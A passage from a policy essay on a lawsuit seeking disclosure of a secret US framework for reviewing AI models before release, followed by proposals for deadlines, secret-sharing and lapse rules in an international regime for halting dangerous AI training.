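### The suit over the American testing framework

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House gave the details of its finished framework for reviewing new AI models only to participating companies, leaving American allies outside the process to guess at them. A White House spokesperson said officials would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. The Next Web points to the stronger argument that publication would help adversaries.

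On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework, its legal basis and the names of participants under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four federal agencies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later that month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

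Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that a late victory would be of little use. A related cybersecurity programme depended on a law that Congress was debating and that was due to expire on 30 September. California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. New models were going through the review under rules that nobody outside could examine in time. The group wanted the records, or reasons for withholding them, by the end of September.

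The government released 132 pages in mid-September, almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The first page showed that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the conversation.

The two sides then narrowed the request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. That agreement may have required the government only to respond, since the law still lets agencies claim exemptions.

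Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of withheld records that came with the refusal. The list includes the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order that the government says covers the legal basis. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could have a model early. The government said the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

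One ground for withholding the framework is the exemption for classified national security information. However, Constantin reported that officials had described the framework as unclassified in August. They may have classified it afterwards, which American rules allow under stricter conditions, or only parts of it may be classified. Outsiders can't tell which, and the difference matters because classifying a document after someone has requested it looks more like a way to avoid scrutiny.

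Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none seems to have followed by the start of December. The new Congress may offer another route to disclosure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. But disclosure would then depend on an election result that C could not have counted on in August.

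Even the refusal was more informative than the 132 redacted pages, because the list gave the number, length, dates and general subject of the records. A finding body could publish a similar list on the day of its decision, without waiting for a lawsuit.

### A schedule for an AI halt

The agreement could set these deadlines in advance:

1. On day one, the finding body publishes its decision, a commitment to the evidence file (a code that would expose any later change) and a list of the items in it. The list gives each item's type and length, why it is secret and when someone will next review that secrecy. It leaves out any detail that would reveal a source.
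2. Within six weeks, a cleared reviewer who took no part in the decision reports on whether the file matches the commitment and supports the finding, and whether A held back evidence that pointed the other way.
3. Within six months, the body publishes a gist. B will already have received its own gist before the decision, so this one is for other governments and the public.
4. The body opens each item once the danger in publishing it has passed. It reconsiders every closed item at least once a year.

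Six weeks is short, given that Butler's team needed five months, but the reviewer would consider only one model instead of a whole country's weapons programmes. If she had to rerun a test with human volunteers, she could report on the documents first and add the test result later.

The body should make a separate commitment for each item. If a single code covered the whole file, outsiders could not check a released test log until the body also released the intercepted report. B's company should have to keep the version of the model that the body judged, so that later examiners can test it with better methods.

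To stop one government from blocking disclosure, the body could encrypt the file and divide the key among five states, so that any three together could open it but any two would learn nothing about its contents. But three states could also conspire to open it early, so A would probably refuse to store its intercept this way. A could instead keep the intercept and agree that, if it later failed to produce an unaltered copy, the body would have to reconsider the finding without that evidence.

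### When a hazard has passed

The body could publish a hacking method soon after engineers fix the flaw, but it might have to wait years to name a witness with relatives in B. Trade secrets lose value as companies replace their models. Test tasks become safe to release when testers stop using them, unless the tasks show how to cause harm.

Openly released models complicate the timing of disclosure. Once anyone can download a model as capable as B's, a method for getting dangerous answers out of B's model adds less to public danger. The White House framework covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it would not show when open models had caught up. The finding body would need to test open models regularly itself, using the same trigger.

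Even after a model is openly released, a transcript of its tests might be more dangerous than the model itself. Experts will have marked the answers, so a reader would know which laboratory steps were correct, while someone questioning the model would have to guess. The body could publish the scores and the testers' methods but withhold the marked answers. It might never release those about pathogens.

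An open model with the same ability would also weaken the case for the halt, so B should be able to ask for a review on that ground. To keep both the halt and the file in place, A might then deny that open models had caught up, so A should not make that judgement alone.

Different people should decide on each kind of secrecy. Biosecurity experts could judge the laboratory steps, and a neutral examiner could judge trade secrets after hearing from the company. A knows most about the risk to its source, but it also has the most to hide if the source was wrong. The body could let A extend a source's secrecy for a fixed period by giving reasons to the cleared reviewer, who could order a fuller gist if the reasons were poor. The United States has a partial precedent in a panel from several agencies that can overrule the agency that classified a document.

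### If the review never happens

To give the deadline force, the agreement could make a halt lapse automatically if the reviewer has not reported within a set period, such as 90 days. American federal courts apply a similar rule to emergency orders made without notice to the other side, which expire after at most 14 days unless the judge extends them for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension.

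One objection is that a lapse would reward B for delay. B could reject one reviewer after another, contest every request for records and resume training on day 91. If its model were over the trigger, the agreement would have let a dangerous project continue because of a missed deadline.

The rules can remove much of that incentive. The body should appoint the reviewer before any dispute begins, and her first report should rely on the file the body already holds, so that she doesn't need B's cooperation. If B still caused a delay, the clock would stop, so a 40-day delay would move the lapse from day 90 to day 130. A standing official from neither side could decide within a few days who was to blame for the delay.

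Delay by A should have the opposite effect. If A withheld files from the reviewer, the clock would keep running, and A would risk losing the halt it had asked for. Without a lapse clause, A would have a reason to stall, because the halt would last as long as the review.

The hardest case is delay by the body itself, perhaps because the reviewer fell ill or the members feared her criticism. Ending the halt would then harm everyone it protects because of the body's own failure. The body could have a deputy reviewer ready to take over and one 30-day extension, if a majority of the voting states allied with neither A nor B approved it. If the body still produced no report, the halt should end. B's company could resume training under inspection, and the body could impose a new halt only after completing the missed review.
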